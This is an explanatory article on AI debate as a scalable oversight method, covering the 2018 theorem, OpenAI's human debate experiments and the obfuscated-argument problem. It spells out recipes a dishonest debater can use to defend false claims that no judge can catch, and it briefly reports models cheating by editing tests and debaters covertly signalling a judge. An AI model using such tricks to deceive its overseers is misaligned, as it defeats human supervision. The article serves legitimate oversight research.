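# How the theory of AI debate was revised after human experiments found obfuscated arguments

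## How AI debate was meant to work in 2018

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems, the debaters, argue over whether an answer is correct, and a person, the judge, decides who won. Three researchers then at OpenAI proposed the method in 2018, along with a theorem on how hard a question the judge could settle in principle. The theorem relied on a generous assumption about the debaters. In 2020, a team that had run debates with human players reported that this assumption fits real arguments badly, and theorists have since designed several new sets of rules to avoid it.

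### Work that nobody can check

Developers shape much of an AI system's behavior through feedback. The system produces an answer, a person scores it, and training makes answers similar to those that scored well more likely. This works only if the person can tell a good answer from a bad one.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei sorted tasks by how much they demand of the person supervising the AI system. The person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and the system can learn them by imitation. Other tasks are ones the person could never perform but can recognise when they are done well, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. In the hardest tasks, the person can neither do the work nor tell whether the system did it properly, because the flaw is too subtle or the output too long.

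Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that misplaced commas in legal texts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so anyone who trains a model to draft contracts needs to know that every passage is right. But paying a lawyer to read a whole contract for a single training score is far too expensive. This problem is called scalable oversight. Weak oversight can also do lasting damage. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, recall that systems trained on slightly misconfigured programming tasks often cheat, for instance by editing the tests so that they always pass, and that in some cases the dishonesty has spread to settings unrelated to code.

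### The game

The 2018 proposal uses an AI system's own abilities to help supervise it. Two debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The judge's instruction can be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses, and each is trained to win as often as it can. In practice, both would be copies of one model playing against itself, the method that produced superhuman Go programs.

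Each debater chooses its own answer, which may be the same as its opponent's, rather than being assigned a side as in a school debate. The proposal therefore depends on one claim, which Irving and colleagues stated as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater that lies will tend to lose to one that exposes the lie, and the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues said that whether the claim holds is an empirical matter, to be settled separately for each kind of question.

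"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans his way. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater expects that nothing more it can say will change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not end when the judge feels certain, since the judge could have felt certain after any of these turns. Alice also cannot switch from Alaska to Hawaii partway through. Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska, so switching counts as defeat. This rule makes sense for trained players, who should each open with their best answer, though it would be odd between people trying to learn from each other.

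A single transcript of this kind proves little. Beth Barnes, who ran debates between human players at OpenAI, told the interviewer Daniel Filan that a win is evidence for the winning answer only if the loser played well and raised every criticism worth raising. Debate is useful for the reward signal it provides over many debates. After training, the system can answer without debating. A person would not have to judge every training debate, because a second model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts, which should be easier than debating.

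### From a whole program to one version number

In the 2018 account, a debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument, which the debaters choose. A complete case for an answer contains every point, every objection and every reply to every objection, which is far more than a person could read.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one debater has written a large pull request, a bundle of proposed changes to a program, and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The coding debater responds by tracing the function step by step on that input. The reviewer claims that a library (ready-made code from elsewhere) called in one step does not behave as the trace assumes. The coding debater cites the library's documentation,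 and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can then look up the version number and decide who is right without understanding the pull request.

In each round of a recursive debate, a debater states the smaller claims that support its claim, and the opponent picks one to challenge. The next round repeats this process for the challenged claim alone. The judge accepts the unchallenged claims as true because the opponent had every reason to attack them if they were false.

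In later theory, a decomposition is a set of subclaims whose answers settle a claim, together with a rule for combining those answers. The simplest rule is that the claim holds if all the subclaims do. Breaking down the subclaims in turn produces a decomposition tree, with the original claim at the top and claims simple enough for the judge at the bottom. The tree's width q is the number of subclaims each claim is broken into, and its depth d is the number of steps, so the tree ends in q^d claims. With a width of ten and a depth of six, it ends in a million claims, and the judge has to decide only one of them.

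In theory, the method works because Alice's answers to the subclaims can combine to give a wrong answer to the main claim only if at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice has to break it down in turn, and at least one of her new answers is wrong too. After d steps, they reach a statement that the judge can recognise as false. If Alice has told the truth throughout, every subclaim Bob could pick is true, so he cannot lead the judge to a false one.

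Counting prime numbers shows the same thing more precisely. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2^30, roughly a billion. Alice states the total and the number in the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the number in the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the halves is false too, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After thirty rounds, they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, and the judge tests it. Until then, the judge has done only simple arithmetic. Irving and colleagues used this example and observed that the same method works for any long chain of reasoning. One debater states where the chain stands at its midpoint, the opponent says which half contains the error, and they repeat the process on that half.

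### What a guarantee would have to say

Theorists need a model of the judge to prove anything about such a game. Irving and colleagues used an arbitrary fast algorithm. The later papers add a human-judgement oracle, which answers one yes-or-no question at a time without showing how it reached the answer. The number of questions put to the oracle on the judge's behalf under a given set of rules measures how much human labour those rules require.

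Complexity theory has famous results in which a weak checker verifies the claims of one powerful prover. These results require the task to have an exact mathematical definition, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the main ones fail when the computation can consult a black box. The 2018 theorem on debate still holds in that case, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives this as the reason researchers turned to a model with two competing provers.

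A guarantee for a debate protocol has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest debater defending a true claim wins, whatever strategy the opponent uses. Soundness means that a debater defending a false claim loses to an honest opponent, whatever strategy the dishonest debater uses. When the judge's answers are noisy, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require only that a true claim win with a probability fixed above one half and a false claim with a probability fixed below one half. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can then make errors as rare as desired.

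### The theorem

The 2018 result measures the power of debate by the class of problems it can decide. The judge works in polynomial time, so its effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Theorists usually treat this as a feasible amount of work.

A judge of this kind who works alone can settle the problems in the class P. If a single, very capable system can hand the judge a written solution to check, the judge can also settle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify even if they are hard to find. For example, filling in a huge sudoku may take ages, but checking a completed one is quick. Irving and colleagues compared this single-system setup to ordinary training by human ratings, where the system may do things the rater could not, as long as the rater can recognise success.

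If an opponent can reply, Alice offers x, Bob answers with y, and the judge H decides. Alice has a winning move on the question q if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) favours her for every y. Problems of this form make up a class one step above NP, and each further statement from either debater adds another step. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The running time may be exponential, because a polynomial amount of memory can pass through exponentially many states. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and the simulation of a physical process over exponentially many steps, provided the description of its state stays small.

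The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that debate with optimal play gives the right answer. The short proof uses a textbook result that every PSPACE question is equivalent to a statement of the form "there is a move such that for every reply there is a move such that...", with a quick check at the end. The debaters take turns choosing these moves, and Alice can force a win exactly when the statement is true. Complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that PSPACE is strictly larger than NP. If they are right, a judge who hears two opposed debaters can settle questions that the same judge could not settle by reading a single written proof. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) contains a proof that for any problem debate can decide, the number of places in the transcript the judge needs to look up grows only with the logarithm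 of the problem's size.

### An experiment with pixels

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that they had little experimental evidence. In their one machine test, the judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one it had to name in advance. The judge alone was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, and the honest debater won 88.9% of games when the debaters chose the six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. If the dishonest debater could change its answer during the game, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

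These debaters had more information than the judge, but they had no hard reasoning to do and could not misreport a pixel. The experiment gives some support to the idea that honest evidence is easier to find than misleading evidence, but it did not test long arguments. The team also played an informal version with people, who argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and found it very hard to lie successfully.

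### The debaters who can always find the flaw

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption of optimal play. Irving and colleagues gave their debaters unlimited computing power, which left the judge as the only constraint.

The theorem holds because it sets no limit on the honest debater's computation, and he has to do all the computation that the judge avoids. In the prime-counting game, when Alice misstates a total, Bob has to say which half of the range contains the error, and for that he needs the true counts. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes up to 2^n takes on the order of 2^(n/2) steps. For n = 200, the judge follows only two hundred short rounds, but Bob needs more than 10^30 steps before he can make his first choice. If he guesses instead, he can no longer find the error once he picks a half where Alice's number happens to be correct.

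The 2018 paper lists unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes among the things a better theory would have to change, and it calls the comparison with complexity classes an analogy. No one expected real systems to be all-powerful. Barnes and Christiano describe the hope at the time in *Debate update*. A capable model might have compact internal ways of solving problems that would take exponentially many steps to explain in full to a person, and in a debate it could explain only the disputed part. After watching human players who knew that an argument was wrong but could not say where, they judged that hope "overly optimistic".

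## What the human debate experiments found

A team at OpenAI began running those debates in the second half of 2019, with people standing in for the AI systems, and published two write-ups on them. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to paying a physicist based on how good the answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers. To find rules that would reward only good answers, the team had people play the game and try to win dishonestly.

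### Who played, and over what

Two debaters who understood a question argued it in front of a judge without that understanding. One honestly defended the right answer. The other defended a clearly worse answer, using any tactic the rules allowed. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. It chose such a high target because honesty has a systematic advantage in the theory, and judges who did only slightly better than chance would not have shown one.

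Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little mathematics. In one, the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The team had also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full and the judge could see only in quotes, but it preferred physics because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar concepts. Suitable questions were hard to find. A puzzle about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what happens but none of the debaters could explain why. Other puzzles failed when someone preparing the dishonest side found a reasonable case for the supposedly wrong answer.

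When the dishonest side kept winning debates with a particular trick, the team described the trick as precisely as it could, wrote a rule against it and ran more debates. Once a set of rules held up, the plan was to try to break it with harder questions, outside opponents and bounties.

### Rules against evasion

The first debates followed the loose format that Irving and colleagues had proposed. The debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare these verdicts with the workers' guesses before reading anything and after reading a single explanation. But the workers tended to rush, so the team replaced them with smart, motivated judges. These judges could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

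Dishonest debaters did well by avoiding questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The opponent pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" meant, and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. Barnes told Filan (2021) that a sharper judge would not have solved this problem. Someone listening to two physicists who each claim that the other has made a mistake cannot tell which alleged mistake to look into. The debaters know which one to look into, so the rules should use that knowledge.

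The team therefore replaced free conversation with rounds. Both debaters simultaneously wrote an argument of two to four claims, within 250 characters. Each then objected to parts of the other's argument and conceded or contested the objections to its own. As in the theory's recursive debates, one contested objection became the subject of the next round. The debate ended when no contested objections remained or the rounds ran out, and the judge's verdict on the last round decided it. The judge could assume that one of the two debaters never lied, so a single clear lie settled the debate, and anything both sides accepted counted as true. Judging this way is much easier than weighing two complete cases against each other.

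Having both debaters write at the same time also dealt with misleading framing. A dishonest debater who chose how to break down the problem could use only true claims and still arrive at the wrong answer. Honest debaters who could only attack that case did worse than those who had made their own, so in the new format both debaters made a case and attacked the other's. The dishonest debater could still offer several true claims that together suggested something false, which left the honest debater no false claim to pick. The team therefore added a question to every round, asking which main answer was better given everything in the round. An honest debater could choose that question and argue about the implication itself.

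That question asks for the better answer because the team had revised the rules so that judges compared two answers to the same question instead of deciding whether a claim was true. Some claims, such as "The king of France is bald," are neither clearly true nor clearly false, since France has no king. Barnes told Filan that comparing answers also helps a debater with partial knowledge, who can say "probably this, but possibly that" and beat a confident answer by showing that it is overconfident.

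### One iceberg, two meanings

Nobody can define an unfamiliar concept exactly in 250 characters, so almost every claim leaves some room for interpretation. Dishonest debaters learned to pick their interpretation after seeing which claim the opponent had attacked.

In a debate about an iceberg containing air, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the tub overflows. The argument used "the iceberg" in two senses. The ice alone does push aside more water, but the tub does not overflow, because the air no longer takes up room below the waterline. The tub would overflow if the ice and air together pushed aside more water, but they do not. The debater used whichever meaning protected the step under attack. The honest debater could try to explain the switch to the judge, but this did not work reliably in so little space.

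The team responded by adding cross-examination. An AI debater is a program, so the people running a debate can save a copy of it when it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no access to anything said since, and show the judge the reply. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "displacement" covers the ice alone or the ice and the air. If the copy says it means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If the copy includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes rather than sinks. If the copy gives different answers when asked repeatedly, the honest debater quotes the contradictory answers.

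The team could not copy human debaters, so it designed two substitutes. In one, a debater who got a surprising answer could return to the disputed statement, and the players replayed the debate from there with the answer held fixed. This required good faith, since a losing player could keep going back. In the other, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answered the question.

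Barnes and colleagues proved that cross-examination extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE. NEXP includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long, provided they can be checked in exponential time. The proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The team also doubted that training would converge under this rule and suspected that the game had no equilibrium. A dishonest debater wants to give answers that all its copies agree on but its opponent cannot predict, and the opponent is also a copy.

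### Payments, bets and screening

At first, the team let the dishonest debater choose which contested claim the debate would examine next, as a precaution. Choosing at random between the two debaters' proposals created another problem, because a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever its proposal was picked, and the debate might never reach a claim that the judge could understand. Barnes told Filan that she worried as much about dishonest debaters forcing draws as about them winning, because a method that mostly produces draws is useless.

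The team's solution was to make a debater give up a small part of its score each time it decides where the debate goes. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can do this several times, reach the flaw and gain more points than it gave up. A dishonest debater whose opponent has made no mistake keeps losing points without finding a flaw. If neither debater is willing to give up points, the debate ends.

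Claims about probabilities needed a separate scoring rule. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what happened, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. The team switched to scoring each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the event happens and about 5.3 points less when it doesn't, so exaggerating loses on average.

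Some claims also depend on one another. A dishonest debater may argue that A and B are both true and together refute the honest answer. The honest debater may be sure that at least one is false without knowing which. Giving each a probability of 50% does not express that they can't both be true. The team let debaters answer each question assuming that the opponent's earlier answers were right, so the honest debater could give A 50% and then give B 0% if A is true.

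Paid judges from an online platform were often inattentive, so the team also began testing them. It accepted only those who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, because a judge who already knew physics would be no use. The team also added a question-definer, who knew about as much physics as a judge and decided what a puzzle's wording meant without seeing the debate.

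In August 2020, Barnes advertised in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* for people who were very good at argument and deception and believed that some dishonest strategy should win. They would debate trained honest debaters, whom the team paid $30 an hour, in front of screened judges who had five minutes to decide the last round.

### The two pipes

By then, the team had an example of the failure that none of these rules would fix. Barnes and colleagues describe a debate about water squirting from two pipes, in which Barnes argued both sides. The dishonest answer was that one pipe squirts farther than the other.

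Barnes believed that without friction or other energy loss, both pipes had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle. Under this principle, a fluid that loses no energy and stays at the same height has lower pressure where it flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure, which would make its water squirt farther.

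As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong. Only energy loss could have made the pipes differ, and the Bernoulli argument assumed no energy loss. But she could not tell whether the principle failed to apply to these pipes, whether it applied but she had drawn the wrong conclusion about the pressures, or whether the mistake came later, so she could not confidently attack any particular claim.

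The honest debater had the perpetual motion argument, which was short and might well have won over a judge. The team did not want honest debaters to depend on that, because the judge would again have to compare the overall strength of two arguments. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

Playing both sides resembled the real proposal, in which the two AI debaters would be copies of one model. The honest Barnes knew everything the dishonest Barnes knew, but this did not help her, because neither knew where the flaw was. Cross-examination would not have helped, since it catches debaters who change their meaning, and the Bernoulli argument could stay the same throughout.

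A counting game in the same write-up shows how someone can produce such arguments on purpose. Alice and Bob can count exactly how many numbers in a short interval have some property. For longer intervals, they have only a rule of thumb, which is right on average but imprecise. They know the exact total for one very long interval, and Alice claims a total that is, say, 8 too high. She estimates each half with the rule of thumb, then adds the same correction to both so that they sum to her false total. Each half is now about 4 too high. Bob's estimates are too rough to show which half is worse, so he picks one at random, and Alice repeats this with that half.

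The excess in the part they are arguing about shrinks to about 2, then about 1, and after that most parts Bob could pick contain no error. If they need twenty rounds to reach an interval short enough to count, and the rule of thumb is accurate, Bob catches Alice about once in 130,000 debates, even though both of them know from the beginning that she is wrong.

### The same trick on other questions

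Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play can be too hard for real debaters. Barnes and Christiano's only new claim was that people arguing in ordinary language can often create this situation. They called the result an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, debaters could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

Their recipe starts from the answer the debater has to defend. The debater finds a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would say and be strong enough to support the answer. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, and repeats the process for each of these two claims. After many repetitions, either the claim under dispute is true, or the debater has collected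 so many false assumptions that almost anything is easy to defend.

The researchers drew obfuscated arguments about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string as trees. At the early branches, they could not tell which half of a tree contained the mistake, and the easiest way they found to locate it was to look at every claim. One reader noted that the honest debater in the ball example had assigned the probabilities you would expect from someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

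### Why the proposed fixes failed

A rule against obfuscated arguments must still allow long honest ones, so Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that distinguishes the two. They considered whether the argument matches how the debater actually reached its belief. An obfuscated argument does not, because its author made it up to fit the conclusion. But an honest argument can also fail this test, because an expert who reached the right answer partly by intuition has to justify the intuition to the judge or build an argument that doesn't rely on it.

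Penalising long arguments that fail if any one step fails would also hurt honest debaters. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments. One had around thirty claims when less than half of it had been expanded. At the bottom of the tree, the largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which the write-up calls "probably unreasonable". The other argument, about icebergs, had more than twenty claims and had reached the bottom in only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular claim, and fixing that claim would have meant covering gravity and the buoyancy of the ice in both water and air.

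An honest debater can sometimes argue that a mistake would be easy to find in its own case but not in its opponent's. Barnes and Christiano thought this might work in their simplest example, about the factors of a very large number. They did not think it would work for physics, and they pointed out that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

A reader suggested that the debaters first write out their full arguments and then quote each other's text, so that the honest debater could point to an unsupported sentence. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she imagined running debate in practice. But it covers only arguments short enough to write out, and debate was meant to check far longer ones. Barnes and Christiano make the same point about checking every step. Anyone with enough computing power to do that can have both sides write out their proofs and use a model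 trained to imitate a human checker to check them, without a debate.

Another reader proposed a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes called this the obvious next step. But she feared that the honest debater's reasons would often come down to a feeling, gained from solving many physics problems, that the opponent's approach gets messy, and a judge cannot break such a feeling down into steps.

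### What a search of this kind can show

Neither write-up gives the number of debates, the judges' accuracy or the share of debates that dishonest players won. Barnes and Christiano use words such as "often" and "frequently", and their main evidence is a set of arguments that they built and examined themselves. When asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes said they had not done this systematically. The rules written in 2019 allowed for two kinds of negative result, either a clear account of why debate fails for some class of questions or a dishonest strategy that reliably wins. The 2020 work is closer to the first, since it did not measure how reliably judges fall for an obfuscated argument.

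Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of these arguments, "eyeballed them", and concluded that someone with practice could get good at making them. She called the work "really not very solid" and hoped that somebody would test whether people can tell obfuscated breakdowns from honest ones. She also said that it would not reassure her much if people were bad at obfuscation, since people do not usually think that way and a model trained to win debates might learn to. The subject could also matter. In mechanics, she sometimes felt that an argument looked fishy, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

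Still, a search by skilled players is a good way to find a flaw in a set of rules, because one convincing example is enough to show it. The counting game is such an example, and it does not depend on how any judge behaved. The search is much weaker evidence that the flaw is common in real questions, or that nobody will find a rule that fixes it.

### A limit on debate and on amplification

Barnes and Christiano concluded that obfuscated arguments "might be an important quantitative limitation" for debate and for a related method, iterated amplification. In iterated amplification, a person answers questions with a model's help on the subquestions, a new model learns to imitate the two together, and the cycle repeats with the new model as the helper. The problem arises there when a question is broken down into subquestions that include some the model cannot answer. Barnes explained in a comment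 that one cannot always tell such a breakdown from a good one without expanding the whole tree of subquestions.

Debate still works on some arguments that are too long for a person to check, so the limit is quantitative. If the debaters cannot find flaws, the judge can trust an argument only when choosing branches at random would reveal a flaw if the argument were wrong. This holds if the argument is small enough, or if it stays correct unless it has many flaws. Barnes and Christiano expected such arguments to be small compared with the computation spent on training, and believed that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither small nor robust enough.

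They also described the loss in terms of complexity classes. With debaters restricted to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may flip coins. The judge could already do nearly as much by reading one written proof. They acknowledged that this might seem academic, but thought it had caused serious problems in the experiments. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer, but they can much less often write down, in reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

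Barnes told Filan that debate was now "significantly less powerful than we were hoping". She and Christiano mostly did not expect anyone to train AI systems by debate. They studied it because it is easier than amplification to run with people and has basically the same limits. Barnes thought the detailed rules had mattered mainly for separating problems that a new rule could fix from deeper ones. She said Irving was more inclined to think that developers would use something like debate.

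Barnes thought the deeper problem was knowledge that comes from patterns in data. A model may rely on a rule of thumb only because it worked throughout training. In a debate, it could claim that the rule worked on the first half of the data and on the second half, and invite the opponent to challenge either claim. But neither debater would remember the data well enough to check either claim. Christiano had proposed a way around this, which Barnes called imitative generalization. People would search once for written instructions that fit the data and that seem reasonable to them before they see the data, instead of going back over the data in every dispute. For example, if every husky in a set of training photographs stands in snow, a model may learn to recognise snow, but people would reject the instruction "call it a husky if there is snow" as implausible. Barnes said that nobody yet had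 a version that seemed likely to work, because instructions that people can read may be far less efficient than a neural network.

Barnes and Christiano had also mentioned the option of finding a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws. The theorists who redesigned debate from 2023 onward took this approach.

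## What makes an argument obfuscated

Theorists needed an exact definition of obfuscated arguments before they could identify the kinds of argument in which debaters can find flaws. An obfuscated argument takes little effort to produce and contains a fatal flaw that neither debater can find with reasonable effort, even if both know it exists. Usually only a few of its many steps are wrong, so a judge who checks a step at random almost always finds it correct.

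A debater can make an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw is. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares such an argument to a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't say where they are, and the programmer who wrote it probably can't either.

Barnes and Christiano also require that the honest debater be unable to convince the judge that the opponent would have found any mistake in the honest argument. This may be because the claim is false, because the debater doesn't know whether it is true, or because the debater's only reason for believing it is an intuition built up over many examples.

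### A number that is not prime

Suppose the debate is about whether N = 136,117,223,861 is prime. Both debaters can find out almost instantly with the Miller–Rabin test, which does a short calculation on N and a randomly chosen number. A prime passes the test for every choice of that number, so a single failure proves that N is composite (a product of smaller numbers), but it doesn't reveal what those smaller numbers are.

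Alice claims that N is prime anyway. She argues that no number up to one million, except 1, divides it. That would prove N prime, because every composite number has a divisor greater than 1 but no larger than its square root, and the square root of a 12-digit number is below a million. She splits the range into ten intervals of 100,000 numbers each and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Bob picks one interval to challenge, and Alice splits it into ten more. After six rounds, only one number is left, and the judge can check it with a single division.

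N is the product of two primes, 104,729 and 1,299,709. Only one number in Alice's range divides N, so only one sequence of choices leads to it. Bob has to pick the interval from 100,001 to 200,000, then the one from 100,001 to 110,000, and so on until he reaches 104,729. If he picks at random, he has a one in ten chance of choosing correctly in each round, so on average he catches Alice once in a million debates. In the rest, the judge finds that Alice's last claim was true.

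Bob doesn't have to guess with a number this small, because a computer can try a million divisions in well under a second. The argument would be obfuscated only if he had to work with pencil and paper. Whether an argument counts as obfuscated therefore depends on how much computation the debaters can do.

Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a published number that is 2,048 binary digits long and the product of two large primes. The security of a widely used encryption method depends on nobody being able to factor such numbers in a feasible time. With ten intervals per round, Alice would need 309 rounds to get down to one candidate, but each round takes her very little effort, since she only has to write down where the intervals begin and end. Bob still knows from the Miller–Rabin test that at least one of her claims is false. But if he could reliably pick the right interval, he could factor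 the number, which nobody knows how to do.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post from the doubly-efficient debate team, formalizes the same example. A team member suggested in the discussion below it that milder cases are common. When the task is to find the best of something, Alice can offer the best answer she has found so far while knowing that more work might turn up a better one. Bob can usually deal with this by working longer and seeing whether the answer changes. This doesn't work with large prime factors, because there is an "extremely wide gap between nothing and finding a prime factor."

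### How rarely a random challenge succeeds

Suppose exactly one of the q^d claims at the bottom of a decomposition tree of width q and depth d is false. Bob has a 1/q chance of choosing the branch that leads to it in each round, so his chance of reaching the false claim is q^−d. If k of the bottom claims are false, his chance of reaching one of them is k times as large.

Bob needs q^d debates on average to catch Alice once. Li and colleagues note that exploring the whole tree also takes about q^d steps, so a debate with random challenges saves no work compared with checking everything.

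Alice loses slightly more often with a false argument than with a true one. In the 12-digit example, if she gained one point for getting away with a lie and lost two million for being caught, lying would reduce her score on average. But the penalty can affect training only when Bob catches her, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that training would go through about q^d debates before that first happened.

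Barnes and Christiano also show how to build such an argument in formal logic, without relying on facts about numbers. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems equally likely to be true or false. She then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. It is the second if A is true, because a true statement can't imply a false one, and the first otherwise. Bob doesn't know whether A is true, so he has an even chance of challenging the false claim.

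Suppose Bob challenges A. Alice picks another uncertain statement, B, and claims that B implies A. She also claims that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is true, both new claims are true, and Bob can no longer find the flaw. If A is false, exactly one of the new claims is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. She can defend the claim that A implies F in the same way. After two rounds there are four possible claims, and each has a one in four chance of being the false one. After d rounds there are 2^d possible claims.

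The construction works only if Alice has a supply of statements that neither debater can settle. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that her general recipe for obfuscating any claim could plausibly fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. A reader of the 2024 post had argued that an obfuscated argument must spread the chance of error thinly over many steps, which is easy with factors but may often be hard, and perhaps recognisably hard. Nobody has shown how often real questions allow such arguments.

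### Other ways to mislead a judge

A long argument is not necessarily obfuscated. Fully explaining to a layperson why the Miller–Rabin test works would take many steps. But someone who understands the mathematics can quickly tell whether any proposed step is true, so if Alice included a false step, Bob would know where to look. Barnes proposed sorting arguments by whether the debaters' understanding would lead them to the flawed part. She hoped a protocol could one day make this distinction, so that a judge could trust some long arguments even though a single error could easily overturn them.

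Ambiguity is a different problem from obfuscation. In the iceberg debate, the opponent could see the trick and only needed a way to show it to the judge, which cross-examination provides.

A debater can also mislead without making a false claim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies debaters who choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In its mathematical model, a debater reports probabilities that are slightly off but within the error the rules allow. If the shifts are small enough, they don't affect who wins. Over many rounds, however, they can convey a good deal to the judge about something outside the debate. The verdict is correct, and the argument contains no fatal flaw for the opponent to find.

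Judges also make predictable mistakes. A reader asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what would happen if people tended to find positive-sounding claims probable and negative-sounding ones improbable, since Alice writes the subclaims and could exploit this. Irving replied that debate is a way to speed up a very large computation made of human judgements. If the judgements are biased, the computation can give a bad result even when someone carries it out in full, so the debaters' search isn't the cause. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines the judge's side of the problem, using speakers who restate true facts from a detective story and then argue for the accusations assigned to them.

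Another reader asked about a flaw that Alice knows about and Bob doesn't. Irving said that the theory assumes the two have the same knowledge and methods. He thought Alice should not be able to hide things from Bob if Bob can also see her reasoning or the material she is working from. He added that this would not hold if Alice were a much stronger or very different model. An obfuscated argument, like the one about the two pipes, defeats Bob even when he knows everything Alice knows.

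### Who loses when nobody can find the flaw

The rules of a debate have to cover the case in which Bob says that Alice's argument contains a flaw but can't say where.

If Bob loses in this case, Alice can win with a false claim even against an honest opponent, so soundness fails. In the debate over the 12-digit number, she would win 999,999 times out of a million against a Bob who guesses.

If a debater can win by claiming that an argument has a flaw without locating it, a dishonest Bob can defeat any long argument. Suppose an honest Alice says RSA-2048 is composite. She can't name a factor, so she argues that the Miller–Rabin test proves it and gives a proof that the test is reliable. Bob replies that one of the steps in her proof must be wrong, but that he doesn't know which. Alice then loses with a true claim and a correct proof, so completeness fails.

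Barnes and Christiano found no feature that separates honest arguments from obfuscated ones, so the judge can't decide case by case. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. To tell them apart reliably, the judge has to check about as many steps as the debate was supposed to spare the judge from checking.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an attempt to give Bob a way to challenge Alice. When Alice claims that an interval contains no factor of N, she implies that she can tell. Bob can test this by secretly choosing two large primes, multiplying them and asking a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some interval. He knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy gives a confident wrong answer, Bob has shown that Alice claims to know things she doesn't.

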